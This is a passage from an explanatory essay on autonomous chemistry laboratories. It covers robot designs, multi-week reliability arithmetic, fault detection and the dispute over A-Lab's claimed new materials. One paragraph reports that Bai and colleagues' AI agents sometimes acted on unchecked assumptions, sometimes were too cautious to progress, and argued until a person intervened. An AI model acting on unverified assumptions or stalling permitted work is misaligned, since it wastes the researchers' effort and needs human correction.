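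When chemistry must exclude air and water, all these operations have to happen inside a sealed box. Liquid handlers can run in a glovebox, and a flow reactor's tubing keeps air out once the solutions are inside it. People wearing thick gloves usually still pass bottles through the airlock and fix whatever breaks. Bai and colleagues had an AI agent plan a glovebox for air-sensitive flow chemistry, with a robot arm, a powder dispenser and a shaker. The agent compared 10,000 combinations of positions for the reactor's sampling unit and ways for the arm to grip a vial, all in simulation.

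Filtering is routine in plates with a filter at the bottom of each well, where suction pulls the liquid through. That is enough if the chemist wants the liquid, but recovering the solid also requires washing it, drying it and scraping it out. Fine particles may block the filter before those steps.

For an extraction, a machine has to find the boundary between two liquid layers that may both be clear. *Organic Synthesis in a Modular Robotic System Driven by a Chemical Programming Language* (Steiner, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) describes a system, the Chemputer, that does this by measuring conductivity, since salty water conducts electricity far better than an organic solvent. The Chemputer joined the separator to a reaction flask, a filter and an evaporator. It made three medicines, including sildenafil (Viagra), without human intervention and with yields comparable to manual work. A froth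 that won't settle is still a problem, because there is no clean boundary to detect. A chemist might add salt, wait an hour or filter the whole mixture.

Chromatography columns that pump their own solvent and collect the product are standard equipment in drug laboratories. A person usually still chooses a solvent mixture to separate the product from its impurities, loads the sample and evaporates the solvent afterwards. Automated systems can do the entire sequence for some small molecules, as Oh and colleagues describe. The Chan–Lam project largely avoided this work because its small reactions needed no purification.

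A robot arm can routinely move a plate between two instruments when both have open trays within its reach. The task is harder when the arm has to open doors, drawers or lids, or when a vial rack is ten centimetres out of place.

### Three designs for a laboratory

A fixed platform avoids most of these difficulties by supporting only one family of reactions. PoLARIS is fast because all its recipes run as droplets through the same tube. A recipe that produced solid lumps could block that tube. A fixed platform may be enough for the middle reading, provided the chosen family doesn't need a step the engineers left out.

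Mobile robots let labs add instruments without rebuilding everything around them. The Liverpool group that built the mobile robotic chemist extended this approach in *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* (Dai, Vijayakrishnan and colleagues, 2024). An automated synthesis machine ran the reactions, and robots carried samples to an LC-MS and a benchtop NMR spectrometer that human researchers could still use. A program following rules written by chemists combined the two measurements, chose which reactions to take forward and repeated the promising ones to check them.

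Sharing instruments matters for exploratory work, where a reaction can give several products that one kind of measurement may not distinguish. But the robots mainly carried samples, while the synthesis machine handled the chemicals, so the range of possible reactions still depended on what that machine could do.

The most ambitious design is a general-purpose robot that works with ordinary glassware. A vision-language-action model can control it by turning camera images and a written instruction directly into arm movements. Developers typically train such a model on recordings of people guiding the arm through a task. This design is attractive because a new task would need new demonstrations instead of a new machine.

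In the simulated weighing test in *Labference*, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.5 completed only 8 and 4 of their 50 episodes, even though each had trained on 180 demonstrations. These were the two models that picked the wrong weight so often. The GPT-driven system did much better, but it needed about 30 minutes of computing for about 50 seconds of movement. The simulator pauses while a model computes, but a real reaction would continue.

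*Labference* lists 24 tasks. Twelve are laboratory workflows, such as fitting a pipette tip and transferring 100 microlitres, lowering an NMR tube into its holder, or clearing the bench. The other twelve test whether the robot draws the right conclusion from something it sees, such as a temperature display or a lid that is already open. Loading a centrifuge shows why a fixed script isn't enough. Two tubes have to sit opposite each other in a rotor with twelve slots, so if the robot was meant to use slots 1 and 7 but accidentally puts the first tube in slot 2, it has to put the second in slot 8. So far only the weighing task has scores, and the evidence from physical robots consists of pilot recordings.

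### Two robots at a real bench

LabEvolver and AgentChemist have both worked with real liquids, and neither relies on a vision-language-action model for the delicate parts. In *LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a language model chooses from skills that people wrote, such as pouring from a test tube. Software checks each action before the arm moves and would block, for instance, an attempt to pick up the pH meter while the gripper is still holding a tube.

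After each trial, the system stores lessons that it can use later without retraining the model. One lesson might be that a solution starting at pH 7.74 needs about 8 grams of acid before the next measurement. These lessons helped most when the robot had to adjust pH and electrical conductivity together, where adding a reagent to correct one can spoil the other. With stored lessons, the system reached one such target in 11 additions instead of 21, and in less than half the time.

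*AgentChemist* (March 2026) describes a robot with two arms on a wheeled base that carries out titrations, in which a chemist adds one solution to another until the reaction is complete and calculates a concentration or an acid's strength from the volume used. A vision-language-action model controls the robot as it picks up and fills an ordinary rubber-bulb pipette. A conventional controller then squeezes out the liquid drop by drop, because people guiding a robot remotely can't demonstrate such fine movements consistently. The controller waits for the pH reading to settle after each drop, and microphones in the grippers detect the sound of the drops.

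| System | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LabEvolver | Pour 10 to 40 grams of water, sugar solution or olive oil | 41 of 43 pours within 0.2 grams |
| LabEvolver | Bring a solution to pH 5 | Succeeded with three different language models, in about 10 to 19 minutes |
| LabEvolver | Reach a target pH and conductivity together | Reached all four targets, with 8 additions on average |
| AgentChemist | Titrate maleic acid | Both acidity constants within 3% of published values; one run lasted 7 hours 49 minutes |
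| AgentChemist | Measure calcium by a colour change | 3.2% below the true concentration |
| AgentChemist | Weigh and dissolve table salt, for example 2.5 grams | Average weighing error of 0.096 grams over ten trials |

These results are useful for preparing simple solutions, but many reactions need much finer control. LabEvolver's average pouring error was 0.081 grams. In the coupling project, each well takes 50 microlitres of each stock solution. That volume of water weighs 0.05 grams, so the error is larger than the whole dose. AgentChemist's average error with salt is more than 400 times the weight of palladium acetate that one well needs. Two of its ten trials missed the target of an error of at most 0.12 grams, yet all ten were counted as successes.

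The eight-hour titration is an impressive demonstration of sustained work with an ordinary pipette, but it adds less as chemistry, since laboratories can already buy automatic titrators. *AgentChemist* also lists some serious limits. The robot depends on a preset layout and calibration, handles solids less reliably than liquids, and has more trouble seeing clear liquids in transparent containers, which make up much of what is on a chemist's bench. Similarly, because people design LabEvolver's skills and safety rules, it may not cope with an operation or fault they didn't foresee.

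### A laboratory that builds its own skills

Bai and colleagues try to have the AI do this design work as well. Their system, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, starts from a scientific goal, photographs of the room, and any software connections the instruments already have. It works out which abilities are missing and tries to build them.

The agent first builds a digital twin, a simulated copy of the laboratory. It searches for an existing 3D model of each instrument. If there isn't one, it builds an approximate model from manuals and photographs, dividing the instrument into parts such as the housing and the door and working out how far each moving part can travel. A camera on the robot's wrist then photographs the real equipment from several positions, and the agent shifts the simulated instruments until views of the twin match the photographs. The simulated instruments accept the same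 commands as the real ones, so the agent can test a procedure in the twin before sending it to the laboratory.

The twin is accurate enough for carrying a plate across the room but not for pushing it into a tight slot, where an error of a millimetre matters. The agent practises those movements on the real robot, with the user's approval. It might lower the plate until the force sensor detects contact, move it sideways until the load drops, and continue down. This loop of reasoning, writing code and trying again is too slow for a chemical procedure, so when a method works repeatably, the agent saves it as an ordinary program with sensor checks and instructions for recovering from expected faults. The program runs without the language model, which takes over again only if something happens that the program doesn't cover.

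One of the hardest skills was loading a plate into a liquid chromatograph designed to be loaded by hand. The robot has to release a spring-loaded lock, pull out a drawer, determine how far it has opened, and place the plate with sub-millimetre accuracy. The finished routine has 28 arm movements and 4 gripper actions.

### The quantum-dot experiment

The main demonstration made cadmium sulphide quantum dots, crystals a few billionths of a metre across that glow under ultraviolet light. The ingredients were cadmium nitrate, thiourea (which supplies the sulphur) and MPA, a molecule that coats the crystals and keeps them stable. The plan combined four amounts of MPA, three amounts of thiourea and four pH levels. That makes 48 combinations, so a 96-well plate has room for each one twice.

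The agent wrote a program of 236 commands for the liquid handler and tested it in a simulator. After the file passed review, the system recorded a digital fingerprint of it, and the laboratory's software would reject any altered version. After the liquid handler filled the plate, a robot arm on a rail completed 19 stages of handling. The arm carried the plate to a machine that sealed it, set it down on a holder to grip it by the short side, and loaded it into a plate reader. The reader kept the plate at 60 °C for 8 hours and measured how much light the wells absorbed and gave off.

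The brightest wells were at pH 10, the highest pH tested, and the brightest one was still getting brighter at the last measurement. A chemist would probably want a second plate at higher pH, and perhaps a longer run, but the demonstration ended after the first plate.

Bai and colleagues state that researchers set the goals and approved the plans. Researchers also made the stock solutions by hand in a fume hood, pipetted them into a source plate and put that plate on the liquid handler. None of this clearly counts as an intervention, but the experiment is much too small to qualify under any of the three readings, since a chemist with the same liquid handler and plate reader might do it with half a day of labour.

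The system's other physical tests are better evidence of how well it adapts. On RoboChem-Flex, an existing flow-chemistry platform in Amsterdam, the agent spent about 90 minutes building a digital twin and a model of how liquid moves through 28 channels. After further calibration, it predicted when liquid would arrive at a sensor to within 1.4 seconds, for travel times of 5 to 10 minutes. It then ran ten light-driven reactions under expert supervision and positioned each mixture for an NMR measurement. An operator had to help it find how deep to lower a needle into a vial, because the cameras couldn't show this.

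In Toronto, the agent found that a stirring device had nothing to hold a vial in place. It designed a plastic holder, printed it, and used a robot arm to take it from the printer and press it into the device. Two other tasks ran only in simulation: a longer procedure in which several robots prepare six vials and carry them between workstations, and a trip through a building and up a lift to an NMR spectrometer.

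People also had to step in during development. The agents sometimes acted on assumptions they should have checked, sometimes were too cautious to make progress, and sometimes argued with each other until a person settled the matter. Bai and colleagues don't report how many engineering hours the system saved, but they list it as something to measure next. That figure would show whether the approach works better than hiring an engineer.

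### Connecting instruments to software

After a robot arm opens an instrument's drawer, either the arm must press a button or software must send a command to start the measurement. An instrument's application programming interface, or API, is the set of commands it accepts from other software. A useful API also reports what the instrument is doing and which settings are safe to request. In the quantum-dot laboratory, every instrument has a status page that software can read without changing anything, and a machine-readable list of functions and permitted values. A central service checks whether an agent has permission to use a device and records which agent has claimed it, which should stop two agents from using the same plate reader at once.

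Many instruments have no such interface, or have one that works only with the maker's own software. AutoDNA's developers wrote their own connections, but if every laboratory has to do that, laboratories will duplicate each other's work. SiLA, a laboratory automation standard since at least 2012, offers a common format, and Anthropic and its collaborators have released a Model Hardware Standard.

A common format makes instruments quicker to connect, but it can't supply information that an instrument doesn't measure. Bai and colleagues found that some devices failed without returning an error, so the agent couldn't tell whether a step had worked. If a plate sealer reports "done" after applying a crooked seal, the agent needs a camera or another sensor to detect the problem.

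### Would the strict reading need a humanoid robot?

CodeandSolder objected that requiring every experiment a human can do would turn the question into one about humanoid robots or about automating every feasible procedure. That objection also applies to the strict reading.

The case for specialised modules is that chemists use the same operations again and again. The Chemputer made three quite different medicines with a flask, a filter, a separator and an evaporator. With a powder dispenser, a chromatography column and a few analytical instruments as well, it could probably follow a large share of published recipes. Modules also do many jobs better than hands. For example, a liquid handler will dispense 50 microlitres into 96 wells better than any humanoid robot.

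One missing operation can stop a whole project. Suppose modules cover 95% of the operations that projects need, and a typical project uses 20 different ones. If the gaps fall at random, only 0.95^20, or about 36%, of projects avoid every gap. With 99% coverage, the figure is 82%. Unusual operations probably cluster in unusual projects, so the true figures would be higher, but the strict reading includes those projects too.

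A general robot could fill these gaps, but it doesn't have to look like a person. Toronto's arm on a rail opened a drawer made for human hands, and both AgentChemist and the Liverpool robots move on wheels. The important abilities seem to be gripping unfamiliar objects and feeling contact. Bai and colleagues managed the finest insertions only after giving the robot force sensing. Legs would help on stairs, and five fingers might help with a stiff glass tap, but most benchwork needs neither.

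Modules also pose a problem for testing the strict reading, because outsiders might choose a project that needs a module that doesn't exist. Engineers couldn't build it without exceeding the limit on human help, so the system would have to build it itself or do the job with a general-purpose arm. The printed vial holder is a small example of a system making its own equipment, but a piece of plastic with three holes is far easier to make than a machine that filters and dries crystals.

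## Keeping experiments running for weeks

A laboratory with every module it needs can handle a day's work well and still fail over a month, because a month's work has many more steps that can go wrong. If each step independently has a probability p of succeeding, the chance of completing n steps without a failure is p^n, as with the 300-step procedure considered earlier.

If a month-long project has 500 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that none fails is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. But the laboratory does only about 17 of these steps a day, so a visitor who watched it for a day would have an 84% chance of seeing no failures.

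If the system repairs 90% of its own failures, only one step in 1,000 needs a person, and the chance of finishing all 500 steps without human help rises to 0.999^500, or about 61%. If it repairs 99%, the chance is about 95%. Making the steps themselves ten or a hundred times more reliable would have the same effect, but that may be impractical for a step like gripping a wet vial.

### What the formula leaves out

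Under the formula, one unrepaired fault ruins a project, but a laboratory can often repeat the part that went wrong. Suppose the 500 steps fall into 20 batches of 25, and the laboratory repeats any batch in which something fails. Each attempt at a batch has a 78% chance of success, so the 20 batches take about 26 attempts on average. The failures then add a little under 30% to the time and materials needed, instead of almost always ruining the project. This works only if the laboratory notices each failure and has enough starting material to try again.

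Running reactions in parallel also limits the damage from errors. In the Liverpool hydrogen experiment, Yeow and colleagues compared 4,669 automated doses with the amounts requested. They classed 53 (1.1%) as major errors, where a liquid was off by at least 0.25 millilitres or a powder by at least 0.2 milligrams. By the formula, the campaign had essentially no chance of avoiding such errors, yet it finished all 912 experiments. Each bad dose affected only one vial, so at most 6% of the vials had one. GPT-5.1 also received the amounts actually dispensed, so a vial with the wrong dose still gave a valid result for a slightly different recipe.

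The campaign mostly used liquids, though. Only 0.3% of liquid doses had major errors, compared with 28% of powder doses. In a batch of 16 vials that each needed one powder, four or five would typically have had a badly wrong dose.

Faults also tend to cluster. The laboratory should expect five faults in the 500-step project. If all five usually share one cause, such as a bent gripper that drops five vials in a row, such a cause arises about once a month on average, and the chance of a month without faults is about 37% instead of 0.7%. But clustered faults are harder to recover from, because a second attempt with the same bent gripper will probably fail too.

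Finally, the formula treats all failures alike, but a silent error is usually worse than a stop, which may delay the work by a night. *AEGIS* (2026), which presents a monitoring system for liquid handlers, notes that a transfer can fail without leaving an error in the robot's log. The laboratory then records a low yield for a well that never received its catalyst, and the algorithm uses that yield to choose the next plate. This false result can steer the search away from the best ingredients for weeks.

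### Faults that appear over several weeks

Many mechanical faults stop the equipment immediately. According to the review *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026), when algorithms propose recipes the equipment can't handle, dispensers often clog and mixtures often set too early. Robots also drop things, and *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* attributes much of these labs' fragility to robot arms that follow fixed coordinates and need every object in exactly the right place. To study recovery, its team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory staged three faults: a transfer that stopped halfway, a missing vial holder, and a dropped vial.

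Software can be a bigger problem than hardware. *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (2023) describes a laboratory that mixes coloured liquids to match a target colour. Most of its failures happened while instruments were receiving and processing commands.

Over several weeks, supplies run out and reagents go bad. The droplet reactor that Volk and Abolhasani described needed a fresh ingredient every two days. In the Liverpool experiment, people replaced the stock solutions every four days, or sooner if one ran out, and bubbled nitrogen through them to limit dissolved oxygen. They also used a second batch of the four related catalysts for the later experiments. If the new batch had been weaker, the model might have wrongly linked the lower results to a change in the recipe. The researchers therefore compared the two batches' light absorption and particle size,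 and found them similar.

Instruments drift: their readings slowly change even when the sample doesn't. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) warns that drift and contamination can build up over many runs without triggering an error. Suppose the LC-MS in the coupling project loses 1% of its signal each day. After 20 days, a reaction with a true yield of 50% appears to yield 41%, and the algorithm may rank the conditions it tried later as worse than they are. Running the same control reaction every day would reveal the drift and let the software correct for it. Equipment can also shift suddenly, as the light did during Óptima's droplet experiment.

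Language-model agents can also lose track of what they have already done. A long campaign may produce far more text than fits in a model's context window, the amount it can take in at once. Late in its better run, GPT-5.1 went back to an outdated amount of platinum, and Yeow and colleagues attributed this to the context window and a failed data-analysis tool. The model also miscounted the batches it had left, and in an earlier summary it overlooked tests from the previous batch, which led it to repeat many experiments. None of these mistakes stopped the equipment, and Möller and colleagues point out that people caught such errors in the Liverpool experiment only by inspecting the model's work.

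### Who repairs the faults now

Graduate students do some of the repairs at A-Lab, the Berkeley laboratory that makes inorganic powders. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out at night, the experiments stop. The robots can't always reset themselves, so a sleeping student gets an email and a Slack message. The student can log in from bed, check the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem.

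The Livermore team places A-Lab at the second-highest of five levels of autonomy. But each of these repairs is an intervention, which the middle reading rules out. Scientific American gives no figure for how often students have to make the repairs. The frequency matters because a laboratory that sends one alert a month is close to running by itself, while one that sends an alert every night has automated the work but still needs someone on call.

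Few laboratories seem to publish uptime (the share of time that the equipment is working) or the mean time between failures, but some accounts give related figures. In Óptima's flow-chemistry campaign, analyses failed in three of 26 runs (about 12%), leaving 23 valid experiments. The platform was busy for only about a quarter of the campaign, mainly because it sat idle at night and stopped for almost two days while hardware was prepared. SAMPLE, the enzyme laboratory, was running for only about 5% of its campaign. These running-time figures don't measure reliability, since equipment can also sit idle because nobody scheduled any work, but they show that counting a campaign's whole length as autonomous running time would be misleading.

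Volk and Abolhasani report that most microfluidic systems, which run reactions in very narrow channels, have demonstrated lifetimes of only hours. Many could in theory run almost indefinitely if someone kept supplying chemicals, but a theoretical lifetime can't show how often a channel would block.

Without a record of faults, a claim that a laboratory worked autonomously for a month could mean that nobody touched it or that a student restarted it every night. The word "maintenance" is also ambiguous. The middle reading allows routine maintenance, but if a developer says a project needed only restocking and maintenance, as AutoDNA's did, readers still need a log to check that none of the maintenance was a repair.

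### Detecting faults and recovering from them

A system has to notice a fault before it can repair it. In *LabRobFail*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could detect failures in simulated videos of robots doing laboratory tasks. They added faults to some of the videos, such as a slipping object or a skipped step. GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether a task had failed in 52% of cases, little better than chance. A model they trained for this task reached 91% in environments it had seen during training. When it supervised simulated robots, their success rates rose by 4 to 16 percentage points.

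Even 91% may be too low for unattended work. In the 500-step project, this detector would catch four or five of the five failures. But if it were equally accurate on successful steps, it would raise about 45 false alarms among the other 495. A person checking every alarm would find about ten false ones for each real fault. The 90% in the repair calculation includes both noticing a fault and fixing it, so a system that notices 91% of faults would have to fix nearly all of those to reach that figure.

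Simpler rules can work when the chemistry is predictable. Óptima's flow-chemistry software would stop the campaign after five consecutive experiments with no product, since such a streak suggested a broken instrument. Only two of the agent's experiments gave no product, so the rule was unlikely to raise a false alarm. In a campaign that people directed on the same platform, 27 of 50 experiments gave no product. If those 27 had been scattered at random, the rule would have had about a two-thirds chance of stopping the campaign even with every instrument working.

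Next, the system has to determine whether it can safely retry a failed step. After the camera problems, Óptima's droplet program retried a failed measurement up to twice before treating it as missing. Retrying is safe there because the equipment can make another droplet. But if a pump stops halfway through adding a base to a reaction, a second full dose could ruin the mixture. The system has to track how much base has already been added, for example by dispensing onto a scale, as the Liverpool workflow does with liquids.

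It also has to stop the damage from spreading. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* includes this in reliability, along with prompt detection and predictable recovery. In the coupling project, if today's control reaction fails and yesterday's passed, the software should set aside every yield measured in between until it has repeated some of them.

Agents seem best able to repair faults in software. In a computational search for laser materials, a mismatched setting interrupted Óptima's calculations. The agent found the cause, corrected the program, tested the correction and resumed the search without help. It couldn't have fixed the problem with the light in the droplet experiment, because the only sign it received was a missing value and it had no way to move the light.

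Developers can reduce memory failures by keeping the record of a campaign outside the model. Óptima stores its results and settings in a separate service and splits the work among several model sessions. Möller and colleagues consider this split essential to the flow-chemistry campaign, even though their main model could take in a million tokens (pieces of words) at once. LabEvolver, the robot that adjusts pH, periodically condenses its history into a short progress record. Wang and colleagues included this record partly to keep the agent from drifting from its goal.

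When the system can't recover on its own, a person may be able to fix the problem remotely. In the Livermore study, operators used a 3D mouse to steer a robot arm while watching through a camera on its wrist. This could save a trip to the laboratory and keep people away from spilled chemicals, though each repair still counts as an intervention.

### What a claim of multi-week autonomy should include

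A month without a failure is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds. A system that fails every ten days on average still has about a 5% chance of running for 30 days without a failure. If twenty laboratories each tested an equally unreliable system, on average one would get through the month without a failure and could publish that result. Volk and Abolhasani recommend reporting a system's average lifetime across trials as well as its maximum.

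The length of a run can also be a misleading measure of autonomy. *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* proposes reporting the longest time without human input, but notes that this depends on how long each action takes. A flask left stirring for three weeks would score very well, even though it would need only a handful of commands. The number of commands completed without help is therefore a useful second measure.

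Suppose the coupling laboratory runs for 28 days, or 672 hours. It is working for 610 of them and stops 14 times because of faults. It repairs 11 of these by itself and needs a person for the other three. Afterwards, chemists repeat 50 randomly chosen reactions and find that two of the original results were badly wrong. The laboratory could then publish:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
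| Uptime | 610 ÷ 672 | 91% |
| Mean running time between faults | 610 ÷ 14 | 44 hours |
| Faults repaired without help | 11 ÷ 14 | 79% |
| Mean running time between interventions | 610 ÷ 3 | 203 hours, or about 8.5 days |
| Silent errors | 2 ÷ 50 | 4% |

The three interventions would keep the project from meeting the middle reading, though a press release might mention only the 91%. The last row takes the most work to produce, because errors that the system missed don't appear in a log. It is also the least certain, because with only 50 checks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%.

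Before a run starts, a laboratory also needs to define what counts as an intervention. *Habilis-β* (2026), a paper on general-purpose robots, counts one whenever the robot exceeds a time limit for its task or an operator has to stop it. The paper's tests typically last only an hour, but a chemistry laboratory could apply similar rules to a month-long run.

*MatHarness* (2026), which studies agents for computational materials science, separates interventions that permanently improve the system from those that every run will need. It seems unfair to count a bug fix against all later campaigns if the bug never returns. But a developer could call every repair a one-time fix while new faults keep appearing. Publishing the number of interventions of each kind for several consecutive campaigns would show whether one-time fixes become rarer.

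Laboratories can also cause faults on purpose. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes misplacing supplies, making grips slip, overtightening caps and interrupting communications, then comparing how well systems stop, retry or return to an earlier state. It also calls for reporting failed attempts, the cost of retries and the worst cases, because a good average can hide a rare but dangerous failure. The coupling laboratory, with a fault every 44 hours, would have to run for about a year to collect 200 naturally occurring faults, while engineers might be able to stage 200 in a week or two. Engineers can stage only the faults they have thought of, so the laboratory would still need to run for a long time to find the others.

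## Interpreting results and judging whether they matter

A laboratory can run for a month without a fault and still misidentify a substance, because a run produces only signals, such as the peaks on an LC-MS chart. A person or a program has to work out which substance produced each signal and what conclusion the results support. Other chemists then have to accept that conclusion.

Suppose a well in the coupling project gives a large peak at the product's mass. The peak might come from a different molecule with the same atoms. Even if it is the product, the chemist might claim that her new ligand works for fragments of this kind when it works only for this pair. Even if the claim is true, other chemists may already know it or have no use for it.

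A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory at Berkeley, had problems with each of these points. The inorganic powders it makes are harder to identify than most molecules, but it is a useful example because few self-driving laboratories have had their results checked so closely in public.

### A-Lab's 17 days

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The researchers chose the targets from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures, and left out compounds they found in collections of published syntheses.

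For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients, and another model proposed a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction. If the target made up less than half of the product, an algorithm called ARROWS3 proposed further recipes. A-Lab tried 355 recipes, and 130 produced their targets.

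X-ray diffraction works because the atoms in a crystal lie in evenly spaced layers. X-rays reflected from successive layers reinforce each other only at certain angles:

λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. Each crystal therefore produces its own set of peaks, and a mixture produces the peaks of all its crystals at once.

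A-Lab used a neural net to propose which crystals were in a sample. A second program then did Rietveld refinement, which calculates the diffraction pattern those crystals should produce and adjusts details such as the layer spacing until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. Szymanski and colleagues trained this program by rewarding it for reducing the mismatch. They used only eight patterns, all from samples of one lithium manganese oxide, although A-Lab's targets included 33 elements.

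### Why a good fit was not enough

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected publicly soon after the paper appeared. He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton then reanalysed the results with their colleagues. They concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

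Leeman and colleagues' main objection was that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. The Materials Project predicted crystals in which each metal has its own fixed positions. In many real crystals, two metals share the same positions at random, which chemists call compositional disorder.

X-ray diffraction can distinguish the predicted ordered crystal of Mg₃NiO₄ from a disordered one. The predicted crystal has a layer spacing of about 4.20 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). With X-rays of wavelength 1.54 ångströms, Bragg's law gives sin θ = 1.54 ÷ (2 × 4.20) = 0.183, so θ is about 10.6 degrees. Diffraction charts plot twice this angle, so the ordered crystal should have a peak near 21.1 degrees. The disordered crystal should have no peak there, and the sample had none. A program that only minimises the overall mismatch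 between the calculated and measured patterns can miss this, because one missing peak may barely affect the total.

For other samples, even a perfect analysis of the data couldn't have settled the question. The peak that would identify ordered MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ is at 9.3 degrees, but A-Lab's scans started at 10. In a compound of lead, tin and antimony, the tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered crystals give nearly identical patterns. The data fit both about equally well, and Leeman and colleagues preferred the known one, a relative of the pigment Naples yellow.

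They sorted their objections to 36 samples that the original paper had classed as full successes. A sample could have more than one problem:

| Objection | Samples | Where the problem arose |
|---|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measurement very poorly | 18 | Mainly in the automated refinement, though the researchers published the fits |
| The refinement used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 | In the researchers' manual analysis, which tried disordered structures when the automatic fit was poor |
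| No evidence that the atoms have the predicted order | 24 | In both: the database supplied only ordered targets, and neither the software nor the researchers ruled out known disordered versions |
| The compound was already known | 3 | In the researchers' claim of novelty |

Only one of the 36, the calcium iron phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉, had none of these problems. ARROWS3 had found a better recipe for it after the first ones failed. Even this material wasn't new, because other chemists had recently reported it.

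### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, replied to the criticism in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) quotes him as having "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement on these samples". He said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, and maintained that A-Lab had made the compounds. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he also presented new evidence that they contained the right ingredients. That answers only part of the criticism, because an ordered crystal and its disordered version contain the same ingredients.

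In *Author Correction*, published in 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had accidentally been in the training data. They then reanalysed the diffraction patterns for the remaining 40 reported successes by hand, confirmed 36 and classed four as inconclusive.

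| | Original paper | Corrected paper |
|---|---|---|
| Targets made | 41 of 58 (71%) | 36 of 57 (63%) |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |
| Novelty | No known report of a previous synthesis for 52 of 58 targets | Previous reports of the same or closely related compositions for many targets |
| Title | "…synthesis of novel materials" | "…synthesis of inorganic materials" |

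The critics had accepted only three targets as correctly made, so the two counts are still far apart. Much of the gap comes from different definitions of success. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts a partially disordered version of the target as a success, while the critics would usually regard the same sample as a known material.

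The two groups also disagree on the facts about the poor fits. Szymanski and colleagues report that they could fit each of the 36 patterns satisfactorily only by including the target. They had the original data, whereas Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published plots and didn't claim that their own fits were definitive. Reviewers also checked the new analysis. The correction seems to be the stronger evidence on this point, although Szymanski and colleagues were checking their own work and many samples contained prominent by-products.

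For the milestone, the machine's mistakes matter more than whether its materials are new. A customer may not care whether another chemist has already described a material, but she needs to know what it is. By the researchers' own recheck, 36 of A-Lab's 40 reported successes (90%) were correct. That is useful for screening, but a customer would still want a person to examine each sample.

A wrong identification can also misdirect the rest of a campaign. A-Lab records which ingredients react to form which intermediates, and skips recipes that should lead to intermediates it has already tested. This can cut the number of experiments for a target by up to 80%. But if the software misidentifies an intermediate, the laboratory may skip a recipe that would have worked.

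*Dara* (2025), from Ceder's group, addresses part of this problem with software that considers several possible identifications of a powder, and compares its performance with that of an existing program and of people. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that A-Lab's approach currently seems better suited to molecules, because a change in composition alters their crystals in obvious ways. Molecules can still be misidentified, though, as one was in a paper on an organic synthesis robot that Granda, Donina and colleagues had to revise in *Author Correction* (2019).

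### Results nobody was looking for

An optimiser can also miss something valuable even when every identification is correct. Suppose one ligand in the coupling project makes the boron fragments join to each other in nearly perfect yield. The software records a yield of 0% for the wanted product and avoids similar ligands from then on. A chemist looking at the same chart would see a large, unexpected peak and might find this reaction more interesting than the one she had planned.

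This is the case for building systems that notice when their predictions fail. A Gaussian process already gives a predicted yield μ and a standard deviation σ, so the software could measure how surprising each result y is:

surprise = |y − μ| / σ

If the model predicted a yield of 45 ± 10 and the result is 0, the prediction was off by 4.5 times its stated uncertainty. A pipette that missed the well could produce the same zero, so the system also has to check the rest of the chart. If the catalyst never reached the well, most of the starting material should still be there. If the boron fragment is gone and there is a large peak at an unlisted mass, something other than a missing catalyst probably caused the zero.

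Repeating reactions that gave surprising results need not take much capacity. If prediction errors follow a bell curve, about 14 results in a cycle of 5,000 reactions would differ from the prediction by more than three standard deviations by chance. If faulty doses made another 1% of the reactions look surprising, the system would have to repeat about 64, or 1.3% of the cycle. Most false alarms would disappear on the second attempt. Identifying the products of reactions that still looked surprising would be harder, since each product might need purification and an NMR spectrum.

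A-Lab followed up one surprise while trying to make CaFe₂P₂O₉. According to Szymanski and colleagues, five sets of ingredients gave the same two intermediates at 800 °C, but a sixth gave peaks that matched no known material in two large databases. The ARROWS3 algorithm tests each distinct reaction route at higher temperatures, so it continued with the sixth set, and at 1,000 °C the target made up 75% of the product. The algorithm only had to detect that this route was different, whereas a curious chemist might also have tried to identify the unknown material.

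Stan Jastrzębski credits the Chan–Lam result to a simpler approach, in which the laboratory tested so many combinations that it tried even a doubtful idea like TEMPO. But TEMPO raised the yield, which the laboratory was already measuring. Large-scale testing alone wouldn't reveal the reaction between boron fragments, because every well where that reaction occurred would count as a failure.

Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, disagrees. He told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries "are not throughput-limited; they are intelligence-limited". His company sells scientific reasoning, so he has an interest in this being true. The milestone doesn't require a Nobel-level discovery. But even when the goal is only a better yield, an unexpected peak can be the best clue to why the yield is low, and a system that ignores it may never solve the problem.

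### How long it takes to judge a result

Several kinds of evidence could help to show that a result was worth paying for, but they take very different amounts of time:

| Test | What it can show | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
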